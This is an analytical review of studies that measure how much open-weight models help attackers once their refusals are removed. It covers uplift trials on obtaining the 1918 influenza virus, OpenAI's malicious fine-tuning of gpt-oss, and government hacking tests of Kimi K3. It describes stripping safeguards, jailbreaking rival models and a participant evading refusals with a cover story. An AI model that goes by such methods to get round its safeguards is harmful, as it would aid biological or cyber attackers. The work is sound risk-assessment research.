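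Reasoning models may lose the most capability when their safeguards are removed, judging by the damage that Yamaguchi and colleagues found, and WMDP might not detect the loss. If a reasoning model does badly on a long hazard test after its safeguards are removed, an evaluator can give it and the original model a harmless task of similar length and difficulty to find out how much of the poor result comes from removing the safeguards.

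## Studies of people using stripped models

Measuring uplift requires human participants, and two early studies of Llama models used them. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people an uncensored version of Llama 2 and reported that some got nearly all the key information needed to obtain a dangerous virus. A year later, Meta's Llama Team had participants plan attacks with the stronger Llama 3 and found no significant uplift.

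| | Gopal and colleagues | Meta's Llama Team |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 individuals, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students | Two-person teams of low or moderate skill, number not stated |
| Time | One to three hours | Six hours |
| Models | Llama 2 70B chat and an uncensored variant | Llama 3 70B or 405B, with search, papers and code tools |
| Would the model refuse? | The chat model almost always, the variant rarely | Not stated |
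| Comparison | The same people used both models | Teams with only the internet |
| Result | Nobody got everything needed, one person came very close | No significant uplift |

### Seventeen people and two versions of Llama 2

Gopal and colleagues, mostly from MIT and SecureBio, recruited people from the Boston area. Each participant played a terrorist who made no secret of their plans, and tried to find out how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not spread if released today.

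The participants put their requests to Meta's chat model and to an uncensored variant called Spicyboros, side by side. They could use either model's answer to decide what to ask next and search the web for papers the models suggested.

The researchers wanted openly malicious requests because they were trying to simulate a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Llama 2's safeguards were far from perfect, but the researchers expected the chat model to refuse someone who announced a plan for mass murder. The difference between the two models would then indicate what an attacker gains by removing the safeguards from such a future model.

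Eleven of the 17 participants made only openly malicious requests. The chat model almost always refused these, and after one refusal it often turned down later questions that sounded less suspicious. Spicyboros nearly always tried to answer, often after a remark about ethics or the law. One participant got past the chat model's refusals with a cover story that Spicyboros had suggested. All but one participant found Spicyboros much more helpful.

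To score the results, the researchers privately listed the key information someone would need and looked for it in the chat logs. No participant obtained all of it. The one who came closest may have fallen short only because Spicyboros gave inadequate or misleading information at a critical point. Several others learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. Both models also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

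The researchers also asked Spicyboros about each item the participants had missed, and it could supply the information every time. They report that a user who can recognize and ignore wrong answers could cover the most accessible route in half an hour. But the researchers already had the list of items, and much of what a novice lacks is knowing which questions to ask and which answers to discard. This second result is therefore closer to a test of the model's knowledge than to a test of what ordinary users can achieve.

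### What Spicyboros started from

Gopal and colleagues put the cost of making Spicyboros at $200, compared with roughly $3–6 million to rent the computing to train Llama 2 from scratch. They then spent about $20 using LoRA to fine-tune Spicyboros on published virology papers, which did not noticeably improve its accuracy or abilities. This single cheap attempt is little evidence of what a more determined effort could add.

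Gopal and colleagues describe Spicyboros as a fine-tuned variation of Llama 2 that ignores Meta's safety training. According to a training record by its maker, Jon Durbin (username jondurbin), the 7-billion-parameter version was made from the pretrained Llama 2, which had not yet been through Meta's safety training, and not by removing the chat model's refusals, as a reader might assume. The starting point of the 70-billion-parameter version is less certain. Gopal and colleagues cite a converted copy of it, and TheBloke's *Spicyboros 70B 2.2* lists Durbin's release as the parent model.

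Durbin also made a "clean" series of models. The page for one of them, *airoboros c34b 2.2*, says its training data leaves out the "de-alignment data" and refers anyone who wants an uncensored version to Spicyboros. De-alignment data would be useful even to someone starting from a pretrained model, since pretrained models also refuse some harmful requests.

If Durbin built the larger version the same way as the smaller one, Spicyboros was not strictly a stripped model, because Durbin never had to undo Meta's chat training. The $200 would have paid for training a new assistant without refusals. The two models in the experiment would also have differed in everything they learned after pre-training, so some of Spicyboros's greater helpfulness might have had nothing to do with refusals. This does not help Meta's case for the release, since Meta had published both the base and chat checkpoints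 and an attacker could start from either.

### The missing internet-only group

The main criticism of the experiment was that nobody attempted the task without a language model. If 17 similar people using a search engine had done just as well in three hours, Spicyboros would have given the participants no advantage.

*Public Weights?* (2023), a personal blog post by a SecureBio colleague of the researchers, argues that the paper wavers between two messages. The first, which the post considers well demonstrated, is that publishing weights lets others easily remove the safeguards. The second is that current models, once uncensored, already help people obtain the key information for causing a pandemic. To test the second, the post calls for a follow-up study that includes a group without a language model. The blogger guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market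 gave that only a 17% chance.

*Propaganda or Science*, a harsher critique, examines the biological evidence cited in a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models, and concludes that none of it is good evidence for a ban. Its author also questioned why Gopal and colleagues had run their experiment at all. If their conclusion was about future models, the author objected, the experiment didn't matter, and a theoretical argument about future models needed reasons of its own.

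One of the paper's authors replied online, conceding that a group using only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed adding one beforehand but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper does not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts, but still expected future models to widen access to pathogens.

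Gopal and colleagues anticipate the objection that everything was already on the internet. They reply that they never claimed otherwise. They argue that a model helps people work out quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to act on a plan that looks easy. This is plausible, but without an internet-only group they could not measure how much quicker or easier the model made the process.

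The author's reply also compared language models to cheap expert tutors. When starting work in a synthetic biology laboratory, the author had mostly asked senior students which protocol to use for some routine check, and a model can now answer such questions. The critic pointed out that these questions are innocent, so a closed model with all its safeguards on would answer them too. This objection affects every study of stripped models, because if most of the help a novice needs sounds innocent, refusals block little of it and removing them adds little.

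Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, criticize an earlier study by Soice and colleagues for the same missing baseline. In that study, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how to cause a pandemic. The research organization RAND and OpenAI later ran larger studies, with 45 and 100 participants, and both included people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant uplift. Peppin and colleagues conclude that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack. They add that getting information is only an early step, and that they know of no experiment showing that better access to it leads to success in the laboratory.

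### Meta's test of Llama 3

Meta's study had the comparison group that Gopal and colleagues lacked. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Members of low-skill teams had no formal scientific or operational training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience.

Some teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had preloaded. That is a better set-up than most people would build for themselves, so it should have made uplift easier to find.

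Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored four stages of each attack plan for scientific accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the likelihood of success. To reduce individual bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds. Meta then combined the scores into one figure per plan. The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than the teams without it, either overall or when Meta separated them by model size or type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of adding to the danger of such attacks.

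Meta does not say how many teams took part or whether their version of Llama 3 would refuse requests. The second detail is the most important one for a model whose weights Meta was about to publish.

Meta describes a separate study of cyberattacks in more detail. The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts and half novices. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group improved significantly. Because everyone did the unaided challenge first, practice could have made Llama 3 look more useful than it was, while a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a benefit. Meta could have balanced both effects by reversing the order for half of the volunteers. It doesn't say whether the model could refuse requests in this study either.

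### Why the two results do not conflict

Gopal and colleagues measured how much more people got from a model that complied than from one that refused, while Meta measured how much people gained from having a model in addition to the internet. Llama 2 could be far more helpful without refusals than with them and still be no better than a search engine.

Meta's study may contain the opposite error. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B answered 3% of harmful biological requests as released and 80% after fine-tuning. If Meta's teams had the released version, they would have had to disguise what they wanted or do without much of the model's help, so a team with a stripped copy might have done better.

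"No significant uplift" also doesn't mean no uplift. Whether a study detects a difference depends on the number of teams and on how widely their scores vary. With *n* teams in each group and a standard deviation of *s* between teams, the smallest average difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With 10 teams in each group, the smallest uplift the study could reliably detect would be about 1.25 standard deviations, meaning that the average team with Llama 3 would outscore about 89% of the internet-only teams. With 50 teams in each group, the figure falls to 0.56 standard deviations, or 71% of the internet-only teams. Meta reports that it checked in advance that its sample was large enough, but does not report how large an uplift it was trying to detect. Its separate analyses by model and by weapon would have had fewer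 teams, and so less chance of detecting an uplift.

The Llama 2 exercise had only 17 participants, which also limits what can be concluded from their failures. If each participant had the same chance *p* of getting all the key information, the chance that all 17 would fail is (1 − *p*)^17, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 16%. The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of zero or even one in seven.

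Group averages may be the wrong thing to compare. A study designed to compare them can easily miss one very good plan, which could matter more than a small improvement in fifty bad ones.

### Novices with closed models

The strongest controlled evidence of uplift comes from people using closed models with their safeguards on. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. All the work took place on a computer ("in silico"). One group could use only the internet, without AI search summaries. The other could also use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

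The researchers reported that novices with AI models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to about three and a half times its original level, which is still a large effect. The table gives results from four of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
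| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| ABC-Bench Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% | not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given |

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices. On the two tests where the table shows both groups, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90 minutes.

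Long-Form Virology was the one set of tests with no uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave every human participant the key scientific paper for that task, so participants had to understand a source but didn't have to find it. The researchers suggest that this removed much of the advantage of having a model. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. On another ABC-Bench task, about getting past checks on DNA orders, both groups scored zero. The models apparently helped most when participants needed to find and apply specialist knowledge, and didn't help when participants already had the right paper or the task was too hard for everyone.

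On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than the novices using models. The novices often failed to get the best available answer or didn't trust it when they had it. Gopal and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when they could extract information from Spicyboros that their participants had missed. A benchmark score for a stripped model may therefore overstate what a novice could do with it, at least until novices learn to rely on the model more.

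It is harder to tell whether these models answered freely. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. That figure comes from automated analysis of what participants wrote about their work, so it mostly shows that they didn't complain. The analysis was also noisy. It found mentions of AI refusals in the notes of 25% of participants with models and 22% of those without, who should have had no refusals to mention.

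Most of the questions were also ones a working biologist might ask, so they would have triggered few refusals. But when Zhang and colleagues ran four models on Long-Form Virology without human participants, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met a refusal could try another company's model.

The study therefore supports the critic's point that much useful help sounds innocent. It also shows that the older findings of no uplift are a poor guide to newer models. RAND, OpenAI and Meta tested earlier systems, and RAND and Meta scored whole attack plans instead of questions with known answers, so all three results may well have been right for those systems.

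Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a stripped open model. But all 13 open models in Reflection's 2026 comparison scored at least 48% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, while the models in the novice study averaged 41% when they worked alone. The scores may come from different versions of the test. Even so, it would be surprising if the newer open models helped novices much less with such questions than those models did.

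### Beam against Kimi K3

In Reflection's trial, 20 novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 virus. This was more demanding than most of the tasks in the novice study. Participants had to write a complete laboratory plan, and none had more than an undergraduate education. The Beam group used a pre-launch version, and the other group used Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting. Reflection hid the models' names so that participants' opinions of either company could not influence the result.

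The consultancy Nemesys Insights designed the scoring with two outside influenza specialists. They chose 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, and a specialist marked each one as present or absent. These marks, weighted by importance, made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the stages in the correct order. To keep the scoring guide from helping an attacker, Nemesys left several key elements out of it, so a high score would not have meant that a plan was complete.

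Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, so the test can't distinguish well between the two models. Without the one Kimi user who scored 56, the Kimi group's average falls from 6.6 to about 1.1, compared with 0.4 for the Beam group.

Reflection sees slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3. If the difference is real, refusals are more likely to explain it than knowledge, since the two models scored within a point of each other on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk requests on SecureBio's refusal benchmark, compared with 64.6% for Beam. Someone who downloaded Beam and removed its refusals might get results more like those of the Kimi group, including the occasional high score.

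Like the Llama 2 exercise, the trial had no internet-only group, so it is unclear whether the Kimi user who scored 56 could have found much of the same material through a search engine or would have scored zero without Kimi. The trial also lacked the Llama 2 exercise's advantage of using an uncensored model.

Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. These trials could test whether written advice helps people succeed in practice. None of the studies of biological or chemical attacks described here tried to test this. To measure the risk from open weights, Reflection would also need to give some participants a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and others no model at all.

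## Why a stripped model may understate the worst case

Removing a model's refusals lets it help with an attack but doesn't give it new knowledge or skills. Someone with the weights can go further by training the model in biology or hacking, connecting it to a web browser, or letting it attempt the same problem hundreds of times. A developer that says its model could do little harm even without refusals is making a claim about the most harm anyone could do with it using such methods. Most outside researchers have tested models with their refusals removed but without any of these additions.

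### What a high or low score can show

Suppose a developer claims that nobody could get its model to score above 50% on a particular hazard test. If an outsider strips the model and it scores 58%, the claim is wrong. If it scores 44%, the claim could still be wrong, because a more determined person might reach 55%. The stripped model's score is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. Roughly,

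worst case = stripped score + damage from stripping + gain from training + gain from tools and repeated attempts

An adversary can drop any change that makes the model worse, so none of the added terms can be negative. Careless stripping makes the first term smaller and the bound less informative. If careless stripping lowered the model's score by four points in this example, a cleaner method would have given 48% before any further training.

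A test score above a developer's claimed limit refutes the claim only if the developer stated the limit for the same test and the excess is too large to be chance. Many developers' claims are about real attacks, and the real harm may be less than a test score suggests.

A low score is better evidence of safety when the evaluator has tried harder to get the model to perform at its best, an effort known as elicitation. A company that spends weeks trying and failing to make its own model dangerous has better evidence than an outsider who fine-tunes the model for an hour, but neither has proof. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes this remark alongside an admission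 Anthropic made the same month. After extensive testing of its closed model Claude Opus 4.6, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction.

Open models may have more undiscovered ability than closed ones, because users can change them in more ways. Casper and colleagues cite research in which longer reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples raised performance well above what developers had advertised. They call this gap a "capability overhang" and consider it poorly understood for open-weight models. Evaluators also have no agreed list of modifications to try. Most studies of tampering use fine-tuning, but an adversary could also merge a model with another one or edit it directly. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) shows that a released model's maximum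 capability can also rise later with help from stronger models.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI went well beyond removing refusals before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make a near-final version of the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training would not change that.

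OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This adversary could train gpt-oss further but could not build a model of similar quality from scratch. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. An adversary near the top of the assumed budget range could therefore afford the computing for a new model, so the assumption that it could not build one depends mainly on its lacking the expertise to do so.

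Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on the GPQA science questions. This is a cleaner result than researchers have had from ablating reasoning models, but the method takes far more computing and skill. They also tested this stripped version by itself to compare it with versions that had more training.

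To make the biology version, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts. For the cyber version, they trained the model on hacking challenges with access to a computer terminal and a browser. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use as a final test, and blocked websites with published solutions.

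### Results against experts, o3 and other open models

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested the open models DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

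The table summarizes how gpt-oss did on the four in-house biology tests after malicious fine-tuning.

| Test | What it covers | Expert benchmark | Against that benchmark | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
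| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. On that test, o3 also scores highest in OpenAI's model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss. The expert benchmarks also vary in difficulty. On Tacit Knowledge, the experts' consensus score was 80%, and every model in the model card's comparison beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On ProtocolQA, no model reached even the median expert's score of 42%.

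SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web browsing. In its wider assessment, which included agentic tasks and manual testing, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model came within three points of o3 on the professional hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues also tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. No model completed any of these attacks unaided.

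### Which changes made the difference

An outsider who only removed the refusals from gpt-oss would have underestimated its worst case in biology, but hardly at all in cybersecurity.

| Change | Effect in biology | Effect in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Large on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero. Small on the other tests, where it seldom refused. | None. The released model never refused. |
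| Web browsing | One of the two main sources of improvement, along with removing refusals | Very little. The model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in 4%. |
| Further training in the subject | Some improvement, but the model stayed below experts at correcting lab procedures | A slight rise on professional challenges, within the margin of error |

The Gryphon result best illustrates why a developer has to remove refusals before testing. The model scored zero, but a fine-tuned version of it beat the expert benchmark.

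The gain from browsing is different because much of it may not depend on changing the weights. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to use a browser before release, and the extra training improved that skill. An outsider who tests a stripped model without internet access therefore leaves out a tool that an attacker would almost certainly have, and WMDP-style quizzes exclude it by design.

The cyber model's failures were mostly general. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored useful hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further hacking practice did little. Another developer's model might improve more with such practice if it had received less agent training.

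Wallace and colleagues also tried training the cyber model on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of the extra methods they tried, including these two, added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help.

Repeated attempts are a bigger concern in hacking, since an attacker needs only one to work. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge each time, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts is

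1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

OpenAI's cyber scores already allow 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the trend in their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many when privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably be deterred on a live system, where failed attempts attract attention.

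### Where OpenAI's own estimate may be too low

Malicious fine-tuning gives a higher estimate of the worst case than stripping does, but it is still a lower bound. OpenAI acknowledges this for the hacking results in its model card, saying that better elicitation could raise the scores substantially. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist data and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also ran the model with simple software, and they cite research in which more elaborate systems, with several agents sharing the work, did better.

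They did not try more pre-training either. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data and used about half as much biology text from several sources. But gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had little effect, so an adversary might gain little from a quick attempt to put the material back. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on one pair of models and has not been tested directly. They also list restoring the filtered documents among the changes that could improve gpt-oss's performance.

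The study also covers only adversaries with limited resources. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope.

### METR's review

METR published its review in October 2025. It had sent OpenAI 17 recommendations before the release, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counts eight as fully implemented, including five of the urgent ones, and considers the sixth urgent one partially addressed. Among other changes, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, trained the model on material closer to that test, and reported how much of each failure came from refusal.

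SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang also reviewed the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations. It declined, for example, to rerun every evaluation with software that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little further gain.

METR approved of most of the changes, but it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its approval is not an endorsement of the release. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions about elicitation and testing that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR initially received test transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on that model first. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says that OpenAI's changes did not affect its conclusions, but that it removed a comparison of the paper's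 draft and final versions at OpenAI's request.

The unresolved recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High capability. METR notes that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the argument that gpt-oss is safe therefore depends on its weakness at correcting laboratory procedures. OpenAI's conclusion is fairly convincing if that skill is essential to making a weapon, but much less so if a novice could get the same help from a supervisor, a textbook or repeated experiments.

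OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. It said it makes the final decision holistically, also considering threat models and safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what score on these tests would have stopped the release, or show that a better-trained gpt-oss exceeds the thresholds.

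No outside group appears to have published a replication of the full procedure on the released weights. Replication would be hard because OpenAI used its own training software, described the method only in general terms and kept the modified weights private, partly to avoid helping attackers. Some of the biology questions are also private. An outsider could still run the public tests on a stripped gpt-oss. A score clearly above OpenAI's would show that the company had underestimated its model, while a lower score might only mean that the outsider had fewer resources.

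OpenAI later relied on the same estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content, reasoning that they had received no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This is sensible, but any underestimate in the original study carries over to the new models.

### Rival models that OpenAI did not fine-tune

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with open models, but the comparison was uneven. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, but tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking without further training and mostly without browsing. They used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals. As a rough check on the value of browsing, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to use DeepSeek-R1.

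The bias can be worked out by letting each model's shortfall be the difference between its true worst case and its measured score:

measured lead of gpt-oss = true lead − shortfall of gpt-oss + shortfall of rival

Suppose gpt-oss scores 60% after malicious fine-tuning and a rival scores 57% without it, but unlimited effort would bring gpt-oss to 61% and the rival to 62%. The measured scores put gpt-oss three points ahead, although the rival would be one point ahead if both reached their maximum. The rival's score falls five points short of that maximum, compared with one point for gpt-oss. OpenAI worked harder on gpt-oss, so the rivals probably have the larger shortfalls, and the comparison overstates the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues make the same point, saying that they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival and that most differences in set-up favor their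 own model.

This bias makes the claim of low marginal risk more believable. It also means that existing open models were more dangerous than their scores suggest, so total risk was higher too. Meta and Reflection tested their own models and rival models without malicious fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the corresponding error for Code World Model and Beam overstates or understates marginal risk.

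OpenAI's statement that another open model scored at or near gpt-oss holds for most of the tests, but not for TroubleshootingBench. On that test, gpt-oss was significantly better than the rival open models even before OpenAI fine-tuned it. Experts wrote the test from procedures they had personally used and that were not available online, so it is arguably the closest of the four to laboratory work.

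Test scores also leave out some of what a release adds. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single high-end processor, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 needs far more hardware. If two models give equally good advice, the one that is cheaper to run and fine-tune is available to more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such differences, which could make the marginal risk larger than the scores indicate. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they nevertheless conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* provides good evidence about relative test scores, but its conclusion about harm is a further inference from those scores.

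### Should the baseline be what others have released?

The case for judging a release by its marginal risk is that developers control only the risk they add. If an attacker can already download Kimi K2, withholding an equally useful model doesn't hinder the attacker, but it deprives everyone else of the benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues count wider research and less concentrated power among those benefits, and note that DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight than it had for earlier releases, reasoning that it could do little about the model after publishing the weights.

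The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer may exceed the best available model by three points, ten releases in a row could raise the best score by 30 points, while each developer could truthfully report a small increase. The baseline can't easily come down, because nobody can recall published weights.

In its own assessment, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead. When Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the assessment, OpenAI added them to the comparison and cited their performance as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. gpt-oss was no safer than before, but its marginal risk had fallen because other companies had released better models. Meta then used gpt-oss-120b as one of the baselines for Code World Model.

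The baseline already exists, and one developer's decision to hold back a model would not lower it, as a defender of the marginal standard can point out. But developers also respond to each other, and a company that releases a model today gives its competitors a reason to call their next models unremarkable.

A better reply is to keep the marginal test and add a fixed limit on risk that no release may cross, whatever other models can do. Wallace and colleagues agree that developers should also consider absolute risk, to keep it from rising gradually to dangerous levels. OpenAI asked both questions about gpt-oss: whether an adversary could bring it to High capability, and whether it would significantly advance open models. A fixed limit prevents a gradual rise in risk only if developers don't move it, and outsiders can't check whether they have while the thresholds are private. METR would prefer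 developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. If new tests require changes, it suggests sharing the updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations.

The two standards conflict once some open model has crossed the fixed limit. The limit would then block later models even if they added almost no risk, while a marginal test would allow them. Blocking them would give up real benefits for perhaps a small gain in safety, though the gain would be larger if the new model were much cheaper to run. *The Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* adds that marginal comparisons are meaningful only if developers share a baseline, which is often hard to agree on.

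Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer could then no longer justify a release by showing that malicious fine-tuning fails to make the model dangerous. The researchers suggest developing ways to stop users from fine-tuning models for certain tasks and making society more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

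## Tests of open models as released and as modified by the public

Some open models attempt harmful tasks without any modification, so evaluators gain little by removing their safeguards first. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16, 2026. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3's hacking skills and published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or from attacking a simulated network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

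### How far Kimi K3 got

The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Models start with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each milestone it reaches toward a working exploit. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

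| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The 76% reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is an average for top US models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking before K3. CAISI had scored it at 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier in July, so a difference of two or three points between tests means little.

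K3's single complete attack raises its average. If the average covers the same ten attempts, the other nine reached about step 15 on average. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10).

The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. It has no active defenders, setting off alerts carries no penalty, and its designers built in a route for the attacker. The institutes therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

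### What Moonshot had claimed

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), makes claims about coding, office work and research. It says K3 trails two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and consistently beats the others Moonshot tested. It doesn't mention refusals or tests for dangerous capabilities. Its closest thing to a safety warning is a statement that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf.

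The government results therefore don't contradict the post, but they show that coding claims are a poor guide to hacking ability. Moonshot reported that K3 was competitive with Fable 5 at optimizing code for graphics processors, but K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. The leading US models achieved it on about half of the flaws.

K3 does refuse many harmful requests in conversation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper introducing another open model, gives K3 a score of 0.975 out of 1 for safety in multi-turn conversations, slightly above the 0.970 it gives its own model. From that score alone, a reader might have expected K3 to refuse the institutes' tasks too.

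### When a test of the released model is enough

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same contrast in that model, which CAISI downloaded and ran on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without giving an openly malicious reason.

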